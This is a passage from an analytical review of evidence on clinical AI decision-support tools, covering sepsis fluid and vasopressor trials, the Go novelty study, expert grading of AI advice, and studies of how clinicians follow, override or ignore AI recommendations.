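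An untested patient has no test result, and the doctor may have had a good reason not to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore followed what happened to these patients and found that many later suffered serious harm, including death. They also compared shifts when staff tested more readily with shifts when they tested less, since the shift a patient arrives on should have little to do with how ill the patient is. That comparison supported the same conclusion.

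Doctors who test some patients unnecessarily and fail to test others who need it have to change whom they test, not just how many. An AI advisor that stayed close to their choices would repeat much of the error, including their apparent overreliance on obvious signs such as chest pain.

Both projects show that experts can be wrong in a consistent direction, and that a model can detect the error if it learns from something other than the experts' judgement. Both analysed past data, so neither shows that patients do better when doctors see such a model's output. The knee project was an unusually easy case because every patient had both an X-ray and a pain score, whereas a sepsis patient's outcome is known only for the treatment the patient received.

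### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

In the original AI Clinician paper, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues started from the view that doctors' use of fluid and vasopressors was "suboptimal". Their system tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Later systems often do the same. *Smart Imitator*, which learns from clinicians' imperfect decisions, also recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and the paper describes this change as supported by clinical trials.

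Two large trials give that claim little support. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports the CLOVERS trial, which ran at 60 American centres and enrolled patients whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid. For 24 hours, one group received vasopressors first, with fluid as a backup, and the other received fluid first, with vasopressors as a backup. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) report the full results of ARISE FLUIDS, which compared much the same two approaches in emergency patients with septic shock.

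| | CLOVERS: less fluid | CLOVERS: more fluid | ARISE FLUIDS: less fluid | ARISE FLUIDS: more fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 782 | 781 | 481 | 482 |
| Median fluid in the first 6 hours | 500 ml | 2,300 ml | 500 ml | 1,500 ml |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 59.0% | 37.2% | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Died by day 90 | 22.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

The main outcome in CLOVERS was death within 90 days, before returning home. It occurred in 14.0% of patients who received less fluid and 14.9% of those who received more, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial stopped early because it was unlikely to find a benefit. Jorda, Gelbenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of an early restrictive versus liberal fluid strategy*, followed some of the patients for a year and found no difference in thinking, mobility or quality of life. In ARISE FLUIDS, the main outcome was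 days alive and out of hospital in the first 90, with a median of 76 in both groups.

If we simply add the two trials together, 20.1% of patients given less fluid and earlier vasopressors died by day 90, compared with 19.0% of those given more fluid. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about two percentage points fewer deaths with less fluid to four points more. The AI Clinician's estimated score had implied a far larger benefit.

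Less fluid may still have some advantages. In ARISE FLUIDS, 0.6% of patients in the vasopressor group developed fluid in the lungs, compared with 5.0% in the fluids group. Peake and colleagues acknowledge that knowing each patient's treatment may have affected what staff reported. But patients in the vasopressor group were more likely to need an intensive-care bed (76.5% against 67.8%), which matters when beds are short.

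On this evidence, an advisor that moved every patient towards less fluid and more vasopressor would save few lives, if any, so a constraint that blocked the change would do patients little harm on average.

### Why the trials don't settle individual doses

The woman with sepsis would fit well into ARISE FLUIDS. Its patients had a median age of 68 or 69, depending on the group, weighed a median of 78 or 79 kilograms, and had already received a median of 1,500 ml of fluid. The lungs were the most common site of infection. Even so, her doctor can't learn from the trial which treatment is better for her.

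Suppose half of all patients do better with early vasopressors and half do better with fluid. In each half, 12.5% die with the better treatment and 17.5% with the worse one. In a trial that gave one group vasopressors and the other fluid, 15% of each group would die. An advisor that always identified the better treatment would reduce the death rate to 12.5%. One that was right 60% of the time would reduce it only to 14.5%.

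Both trials looked for groups of patients who responded differently and found none. But in CLOVERS, the confidence interval for patients with pneumonia ran from 5.6 percentage points fewer deaths with less fluid to 9.9 points more, so the choice could still have a large effect in either direction for someone like the woman. Shapiro and colleagues say that more sophisticated measurements, such as blood markers, might still identify patients who do better with one approach.

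The trials also left out many of the patients for whom the choice might matter most. Doctors in CLOVERS had to approve each patient's participation, so patients they considered unsuitable for either approach did not take part. ARISE FLUIDS had a similar rule and excluded people with conditions, such as heart failure, that limit how much fluid they can safely receive. The results therefore apply mainly to patients for whom doctors had no strong preference.

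The trials also left much of the AI Clinician's advice untested. Komorowski and colleagues explain that it recommended low doses of vasopressor for more patients, at every level of severity, not only in shock. CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS enrolled only patients with low blood pressure, so neither tested vasopressors for milder sepsis.

This means that any benefit from an advisor's departures must come from choosing the right patients and not from a general preference for vasopressors, though it isn't evidence that individual dosing works. Designers could check how much of their system's advice reflects only that preference by comparing it with a simple rule that shifts every patient's doses by the same amount. If the two give similar advice, the trials are a good guide to what the system would achieve.

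A trial of an individual advisor would need to be large. CLOVERS needed 2,320 patients for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 15% to 10.5%. By the same standard, the advisor that always chose correctly would need a trial of about 8,000 patients, and the one that was right 60% of the time would need about 210,000.

### Unfamiliar moves in Go

In the board game Go, every game has a clear winner and a program can estimate how good each move was. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this to study what happened to professional players after the program AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee said afterwards that the program's moves made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

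The researchers analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the program KataGo chose the best alternative it could find and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The smaller the difference, the better the human's move. The researchers called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence that no earlier game in the collection had followed.

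The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, and players began leaving familiar sequences earlier. Before the superhuman programs appeared, a novel move lowered a player's winning chances by about 0.61 percentage points more than a familiar one did. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

Players did more than memorize the programs' choices. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's preferred move, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose later in the opening too, where nearly every position is new and memorized answers are of little use. Because the study compares periods, it can't prove that novelty caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open. Modern players study programs like KataGo, so its ratings may favour their style, although it is strong enough that its judgement deserves more trust than theirs.

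These results support both sides of the argument about whether advisors should stay close to expert practice. Professional players had spent decades in a tradition that could have been better, even though they learned who had won after every game. They would have learned much less from a program held close to how they played in 2015. But before the programs arrived, unfamiliar moves were on average worse than familiar ones, and they remained slightly worse afterwards. An expert with no better guide had good reason to stay with familiar moves. Players gained such a guide after 2016, when they could check unfamiliar ideas against a program that was better than they were.

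Doctors have no such program to check with. KataGo explored 10,000 continuations for each move it rated. A patient receives one treatment, and survival depends on the illness and hundreds of other decisions as well as the dose in question. The result may not be known for weeks. ARISE FLUIDS took four years to recruit 1,000 patients for one comparison. Detecting a fall in deaths from 15% to 14% with the reliability that CLOVERS aimed for would take about 52,000 patients, and recruiting them at the pace of either trial would take more than a century. Larger networks of hospitals could recruit faster, but a medical advisor that departs from practice will still get far less correction than a Go player does.

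### When experts grade the advice

Because outcomes are slow to arrive, researchers often test medical AI by asking doctors to grade its advice, sometimes alongside advice from other doctors. This is quick, and it works well for mistakes that experts can recognize. A panel with time to think can notice that a busy doctor forgot an allergy or missed an abnormal test result. An AI that makes fewer such mistakes will get higher grades, and those grades will reflect a real improvement in its advice.

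Expert grading works much less well when the experts are wrong. In 2008, a panel of stroke specialists following the national guidelines would have marked down an AI for advising against compression stockings. After the 2009 trial, the same advice would have earned a good grade, though it was equally good for patients in both years.

Adding more graders can make this worse, even though designers usually do it to make a panel's verdict more reliable. Suppose 30% of doctors prefer the better of two treatments, 70% prefer the worse one, and each doctor approves only advice that matches their own preference. A majority of a three-doctor panel will approve the better treatment 22% of the time. With nine doctors, the figure falls to 10%. The problem may be less severe in practice, because real graders can change their minds when an AI gives good reasons. But persuasive reasons can also win approval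 for bad advice.

The knee network would have had the same difficulty. The radiologists' grade and the other features they commonly measure explained only 73% of the variation in its scores. A test of agreement with radiologists would have counted the remaining 27% as error, even though the network predicted patients' pain better than the radiologists' grade did.

The AI Clinician's developers raised a similar objection when critics argued that nearly two-thirds of the patients had no need of the system because they had received no vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this "implies that human doctors are the gold standard". They were right that doctors' choices can't establish which patients needed the drug, but that doesn't show that the AI's choices were better. If an advisor's designers dismiss every disagreement with experts as the experts' mistake, the advisor can't fail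 any test that experts set.

One better test would use questions that a trial is about to answer. Researchers could record the advice of an AI and of a group of doctors before the results appear, then score both against the trial. This would reward an advisor for being right when most experts are wrong. It would also penalize one that departs from practice without good reason. In 2023, for example, it would have counted against the stronger claims for early vasopressors. The test would cover only questions that someone has funded a trial to answer, and it would measure advice about groups of patients, so it would not show whether 100 ml was the right amount of fluid for the woman.

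## How clinicians follow, override or ignore advice with real patients

A clinician may follow an AI's advice, read it and reject it, or never look at it. If a treatment differs from the advice, the patient's record usually can't show whether the clinician overrode the advice or didn't read it. The difference matters to designers because better advice might prevent a mistaken override but can't help a clinician who never looks at it. Researchers have more control in experiments with simulated cases, but only studies in working clinics can show what clinicians do with advice when other patients are waiting.

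### A randomized trial in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often no senior colleague to consult. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 officers to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial included 9,691 patients.

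As an officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which looks for mistakes and omissions. A green mark means no concerns, yellow means a minor concern, and red means a critical one. The officer can accept, modify or disregard the advice. AI Consult's instructions direct it to follow the national treatment guidelines, and in that sense it stays close to accepted practice, although it has no KL penalty holding it to what Kenyan clinicians do.

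The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The largest clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others.

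Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Their results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or were hospitalized. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events that rare.

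The officers' records did improve. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 71% greater with the tool. Ratings for diagnosis and for the completeness of the notes rose by similar amounts. But officers gave antibiotics to patients with a fever almost as often with the tool (76%) as without it (79%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this habit may be too ingrained for the advice to change, although they had only 315 such patients.

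### What officers did with red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in 28.4% of cases.

That last figure covers all 1,000 decisions, including decisions to follow the advice, so it is not the share of overrides that were justified. Only 232 decisions were overrides, so they can explain only a minority of the 716 unjustified decisions. Even if the panel had faulted every override and all 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, the other 289 unjustified decisions would have to come from officers who followed an alert partly. Partly following an alert therefore led to more unjustified decisions than overriding one did. For example, an officer might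 order the test that the alert recommended but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

The panel may have judged some officers too harshly because it worked from records. An officer might have had a good reason that was not in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford the test.

A low rate of adherence to advice can reflect sound decisions. For example, a doctor may rightly dismiss a drug-interaction warning because she is already monitoring the patient for it. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review of randomized trials of drug-advice systems, found that clinicians' adherence ranged from 17% to 74% in the five studies that measured it. Those percentages don't show which system gave better advice, because they don't separate sensible refusals from mistaken ones.

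### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

Penda had tested an almost identical version of AI Consult earlier in 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool at 15 of the clinics. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients, but that difference could easily be chance.

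One explanation is that most of these errors do patients no noticeable harm within a week or two. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 72 per 1,000. If that was a 13% reduction, the raters must have found a treatment error in roughly 55% of visits without the tool, yet few of those patients reported that they were still unwell. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician prescribes. If one error in 50 leads to treatment failure, preventing 72 errors would prevent only one or two failures. The later trial could reliably detect only a reduction of at least about ten failures per 1,000 visits.

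The other explanation is that the raters saw only the notes, not the patients. AI Consult prompts officers to record details such as missing vital signs, so their notes can improve more than their treatment does. Grades from the language model GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, a larger effect than the physicians found. A language model may give better grades to notes that contain the details another language model prompted officers to record.

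In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers saw 660 real patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic examined each patient separately and provided the treatment, so no patient was treated on the basis of the feedback. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

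The on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The feedback reduced that share by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues also asked more highly trained academic doctors to review the notes of 59 patients, mostly chosen because the on-site physician had seen serious problems or a large change between the two plans. These doctors judged that the feedback had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians put the reduction at 4 points, which could also be chance.

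The two groups disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have learned something from the patients that made more treatment seem unlikely to help. Either way, a study's conclusion could depend on which group it uses as judges.

Laboratory tests gave a check that did not depend on a doctor's opinion. After the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia. One was positive (4%), compared with 11% when the researchers tested nearly everyone with symptoms. The feedback also led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. In the remaining case, the model had advised confirming that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

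The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, but they followed only 34% of its recommendations. They followed recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the on-site physician's only slightly more often than those that would have moved it further away (37% versus 34%). They were more selective about prescriptions (52% versus 35%). This comparison uses one physician's plan as the standard, so some of the advice that moved away from it may have been good.

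### Advice that nobody reads

In the 2025 study, AI Consult also ran invisibly for the officers without access to it, recording the alerts they would have seen, so Penda could measure the effect of showing them. In the first month, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved was only slightly lower among officers who could see the alerts than among those who could not.

An unresolved alert might mean that the officer had not seen it, had not read it or had decided against its advice. Penda's managers watched officers at work and found some practical causes. The software had become slow, so advice often came too late. Some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Even when the patient was still in the clinic, it was awkward for officers to withdraw a plan they had just explained.

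Penda cut the average response time to less than three seconds and asked officers to write their notes during the visit. Respected colleagues coached them, and managers showed each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate then fell substantially. The share of visits in which the officer's first entries triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. This suggests officers were learning to avoid the problems that triggered alerts. Counting only how often they acted on an alert would miss this change.

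Most of these measures left the content of the advice alone, but one moved the tool closer to existing practice. In early tests, the tool gave too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too great a change in how officers worked, so Penda relaxed the standard. Penda constrained the tool in this way to improve adherence, and as a result some incomplete histories no longer trigger a red alert.

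Few studies have measured these problems in working emergency departments. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that only 8 of its 20 studies had tested a tool in live or prospective use. A more recent study followed emergency doctors for four weeks while they had access to SHAKED, a system built from several language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over that period, even though reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

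Doctors also used the system less as a shift went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour. If a doctor had a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, the chance would be about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but departments may also become more crowded during a shift, or the later patients may be different. Doctors remained more willing to use the system for some tasks, especially radiology consultations. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours whether or not their unit had the system.

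A doctor who doesn't open the system can't know whether its advice is conventional, so keeping the advice close to existing practice can't help that doctor's patient, though it might have earned the doctor's trust on earlier occasions. The newer AI Consult displays advice automatically, so clinicians don't have to open anything, but each unnecessary interruption gives them another reason to ignore the next one.

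### Pulling doctors towards a protocol

SEP-1, the measure American hospitals use to report on sepsis care, is a 63-step protocol. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, used a language model to help emergency doctors follow it more closely. They randomized 66 doctors at two San Diego hospitals. The model checked each sepsis patient's record at discharge, and human reviewers confirmed the result. Doctors in the AI group then received an email that congratulated them or explained which steps they had missed, and sometimes a call from the head of the sepsis programme. The other doctors received similar feedback, usually three or four months later, and only if their patient was in the small sample that the hospitals report.

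Doctors in the AI group complied with SEP-1 for 82.9% of patients, compared with 70.1% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). The feedback came too late for doctors to follow or override it with the patient it described, so it could only change how they treated or documented later patients.

Most of the gain came from the requirement to give 30 ml of fluid per kilogram. Doctors in the AI group failed to meet it for 1.7% of patients, compared with 13.2% for the other doctors. But a doctor can also meet the requirement by giving less fluid and recording a reason, such as heart failure. Boussina and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in the share of patients who received the full amount, and they acknowledge that much of the improvement may be better documentation. If a doctor at one of these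 hospitals had followed the bedside AI's advice to give the woman with sepsis less fluid, the doctor would probably have received an email, unless the notes explained why.

The trial found no significant difference in deaths or intensive-care admissions, though with 301 patients it could have detected only a very large one. It is also unclear whether the protocol itself saves lives. *Another study questions SEP-1 bundle* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports on a study of 590 sepsis patients in which those who received compliant care died less often. But they were also younger and less ill on average, and the gap in deaths was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for such differences. An advisor can therefore bring doctors closer to accepted practice without any evidence that patients benefit.

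### Insulin doses close to the doctors' own

Adherence was much higher in a small trial of an advisor that learned partly by imitating doctors. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. They rewarded it for good blood glucose and also trained it to imitate clinicians' past doses, to keep its recommendations within a reasonable range. On records from the hospital where it was trained, its doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.1 units.

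When specialists at a Shanghai hospital first reviewed the AI's treatment plans for 20 patients, they considered about 70% acceptable. They were slow to adopt the plans, but at a second review at least two weeks later they adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues then ran a five-day trial with 16 patients, in which doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group, and the patients were in hospital to improve their blood sugar control, so many would probably have improved anyway.

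The gap between the 90.2% of insulin recommendations that doctors adopted and the 19.5% of red alerts that Kenyan officers followed fully does not show that staying close to existing practice makes clinicians more likely to follow advice, because the two percentages measure different things. AI Consult gives a red alert only when it finds a serious problem in the officer's notes, so following one nearly always means making a change. The insulin system made a recommendation for every dose, including doses on which the doctor already agreed. If doctors would have chosen the same dose 85% of the time and accepted a third of the remaining recommendations, the adoption rate would be 90%, even though they rejected two-thirds of the recommendations that differed from their own choice.

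To measure an advisor's influence, researchers need to know what the clinician planned before seeing the advice. In the Nigerian study, each health worker wrote a plan first. The insulin trial reports only how often doctors adopted the recommendation, so it can't show how much the system changed their decisions.

### When advice matches the guidelines

Officers using the original version of AI Consult had to press a button to receive advice. From July to September 2024, they did so in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations, and use rose in nearly every clinic during that period. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 consultations in which an officer had asked for the most detailed kind of advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of these consultations, and the officer changed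 nothing in response in 62% of them.

If those consultations were typical, officers did not look at the advice in 53% of all consultations, looked but changed nothing in 29%, and made a change in 18%. Changing nothing was often reasonable, because the reviewers found no safety problem in most of the original notes. But in a quarter of the consultations they reviewed, the officer continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the tool.

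Officers were more likely to adopt the tool's potentially harmful advice than its beneficial advice. The reviewers judged 115 of the responses potentially harmful, and officers adopted 67 of these (58%) at least partly, though follow-up found no patient who suffered as a result. Officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The gap may be partly because beneficial advice usually requires a change, while an officer can adopt some harmful advice by doing nothing. When the researchers checked the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's notes.

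The tool also gave some impractical advice, such as recommending a drug the clinic did not stock. In interviews, officers said that suggestions like these reduced their confidence in the tool. Limiting an advisor to locally available treatments might therefore help officers trust its other advice.

These results complicate the argument that doctors will accept advice if it stays close to expert practice. Almost all of AI Consult's advice was close to the guidelines, but any advice to change a plan still departed from what the officer intended. Advice close to a clinician's own plan is easy to follow but can do little to improve it. None of these studies randomly varied how far the advice departed from practice, so a tighter constraint might still raise adherence somewhat. It would not be enough by itself, because clinicians often left even guideline-based advice unread or unused.

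## Whether clinicians can tell good departures from bad ones

If doctors accepted good departures from expert practice and refused bad ones, designers could let an advisor recommend whatever it estimated to be best and rely on doctors to filter its advice. Clinic records, including those from the Kenyan trial, rarely show whether a clinician was right to refuse advice. Experiments avoid this problem by scripting the advice or using cases with a known answer.

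### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

Festor and colleagues ran their simulated ward at Imperial College London, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each of the 38 doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, read the AI's recommendation and chose again. The doctors believed the advice came from a system that had done well on past records, but the researchers had written all of it. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One of the unsafe ones was a large increase in norepinephrine for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

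In the 228 trials, doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give them. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses, which also includes cases where a doctor would not have stopped the dose but asked for a senior opinion. Including them is reasonable, since a senior doctor would probably have stopped the dose. But the 29% doesn't include requests for a senior opinion, which doctors also made after 36% of safe recommendations, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with it.

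The practical effect of those rates depends on how often the advisor is wrong. If 10% of its recommendations were unsafe, doctors like these would stop 344 in every 1,000, of which 83 would be unsafe and 261 safe, and they would let 17 unsafe ones through. If only 1% were unsafe, they would stop about 295, of which only eight would be unsafe. As an advisor improved, safe recommendations would make up a larger share of those that doctors stopped.

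Doctors would probably intervene less than 83% of the time when a real advisor made an error. The study defined "unsafe" as an extreme underdose or overdose, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate how often doctors would intervene. A dose that is wrong by a third would be harder to spot.

The definition also leaves out good departures. The researchers designed the unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and a panel of intensive-care specialists checked them. If one of those doses would have helped the patient, the researchers would still have counted stopping it as a success. The experiment therefore shows that doctors can recognize advice other doctors would reject. Festor and colleagues describe the harder problem as a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which an AI's unusual advice is better on average but sometimes worse, and the doctor has no context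 for telling which it is in a given case.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, and the recordings give some idea of how they decided. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so they had noticed something odd. But they did not look more at the AI's explanation, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out why the AI disagreed with them. They may have just compared the AI's dose with their own. That is enough to catch an absurd recommendation, but a doctor who doesn't look for the reason behind a surprising recommendation can't discover that the reason is good.

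Asking a colleague sometimes helped. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials and senior doctors in 28%, and the two groups stopped or referred unsafe advice about equally often. But when the nurse followed a script urging each doctor to reconsider, two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and let an unsafe dose go ahead.

### How far advice moves the dose

A doctor can reject a recommendation and still move towards it. Researchers measure this by the weight on advice:

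weight = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. If the woman's doctor planned 500 ml of fluid, read the AI's recommendation of 100 ml and settled on 300 ml, the weight would be 0.5.

On the simulated ward, the weight doctors gave the AI's advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were extreme, a similar weight could produce a much larger change. Doctors changed the norepinephrine dose by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. A change of 0.08 is nearly the whole dose that the AI recommends for the woman. Fluid rates changed more after safe advice, by an average of 80 ml an hour, compared with 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice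 also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have undone some of the change.

A closeness constraint can therefore protect patients even when doctors only partly follow the AI's advice. Suppose a doctor plans to give norepinephrine at 0.1 and moves 30% of the way toward whatever dose the AI recommends. A mistaken recommendation of 0.6 would raise the dose to 0.25. If the constraint capped recommendations at 0.2, the dose would rise only to 0.13.

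Keeping AI advice close to expert practice would matter less as a protection if doctors gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own judgement, but the evidence on that is indirect. Research reviewed in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) found that people favour their own opinion even over good advice, and resist an algorithm's advice more when they already hold a strong view. Bad advice still moved their numerical estimates by about 10%, compared with about 30% for average advice and almost 50% for advice they considered perfect. These findings are about people's confidence and the quality of the advice, which often go together with distance from their own judgement but are not the same thing.

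*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct but still ambiguous evidence. Cancer doctors set the radiation dose for the rest of a patient's treatment, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, and changed 75 of 144 decisions. The change in dose correlated with the gap between the AI's dose and the doctor's first choice (0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer). This does not establish that more distant advice moves doctors further. The researchers counted increases as positive and decreases as negative, so the correlation would be positive even if every doctor moved the same small distance towards the AI. A proper test would vary the gap at random while keeping the quality of the advice the same, and none of these clinical experiments did that.

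Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients each on a computer. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw no suggestion, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Seeing the AI's doses shifted prescriptions by 90 ml an hour for fluid and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressor, compared with seeing no suggestion. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted them by 70 ml and 0.04 micrograms, which was not statistically significant. The two sources recommended different doses, so this doesn't prove that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues.

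Doctors' prescriptions became more varied when the suggested dose was higher than usual, and more alike when it was lower. An advisor that recommended more vasopressor than usual might therefore persuade only some doctors, so that similar patients would receive more varied treatment than before.

### Diagnoses with a known answer

Diagnosis makes it easier to count how often doctors are right to disagree with an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 100 ear images to 13 clinicians at a hospital in Seoul. Three months later, the clinicians diagnosed the same images again with the AI's answers shown. The AI correctly classified 95 of the 100 images as one of two common diseases or neither.

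The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of their final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, 31.7% were correct. The AI was so accurate that most disagreements were bound to be the clinician's mistake, so the low figure is not strong evidence of poor judgement.

A better measure is how clinicians treated right and wrong advice separately. They rejected at least 67% of the wrong advice (at least 33 rejections and 16 acceptances) and at most 16% of the right advice (at most 71 rejections and 379 acceptances), which is fairly good discrimination. But the AI got only five images wrong, and its errors on another five might have been harder to spot.

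| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accepted the AI's answer after disagreeing | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct when they rejected it | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Correct with the AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

All three groups of clinicians improved greatly with the AI's help, from 64% correct overall to 90%, but none matched the AI's own 95%. They would have done better to accept every answer it gave. The professors were the most accurate on their own, but the senior residents overtook them when both had the AI's help, partly because the professors rejected its answers more often. Despite their expertise, some professors also changed a correct diagnosis to match the AI's error.

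The clinicians' memory or experience may have contributed to the improvement, because everyone did the unaided reading first. Some changes in their answers had nothing to do with the AI. In 33 readings, a clinician's first answer was correct and matched the AI's, but the clinician gave a wrong answer three months later. The study also can't show what clinicians do when an AI is right and the experts are wrong, because the correct answers came from two ear specialists and the researchers discarded every image on which the two disagreed.

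Other clinicians have done worse at separating right advice from wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists relied only slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Those who trusted the system more were better at adopting correct advice but worse at resisting incorrect advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite another skin-disease study, in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with a wrong AI answer.

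### Learning from patients' recoveries

A doctor who can't judge a recommendation at the time might still learn from what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this on 223 physicians in two online experiments. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

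The group labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% for all patients. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Useful drug: "highly sensitive" | Useful drug: "less sensitive" | Useless drug: "highly sensitive" | Useless drug: "less sensitive" |
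|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians withheld a useful drug from nearly half the patients with the less favourable label. They also believed that a useless drug worked, and worked better for the patients the AI had picked out. In the first experiment, the size of the effect did not depend on how reliable they thought the AI was or on their general attitude to AI.

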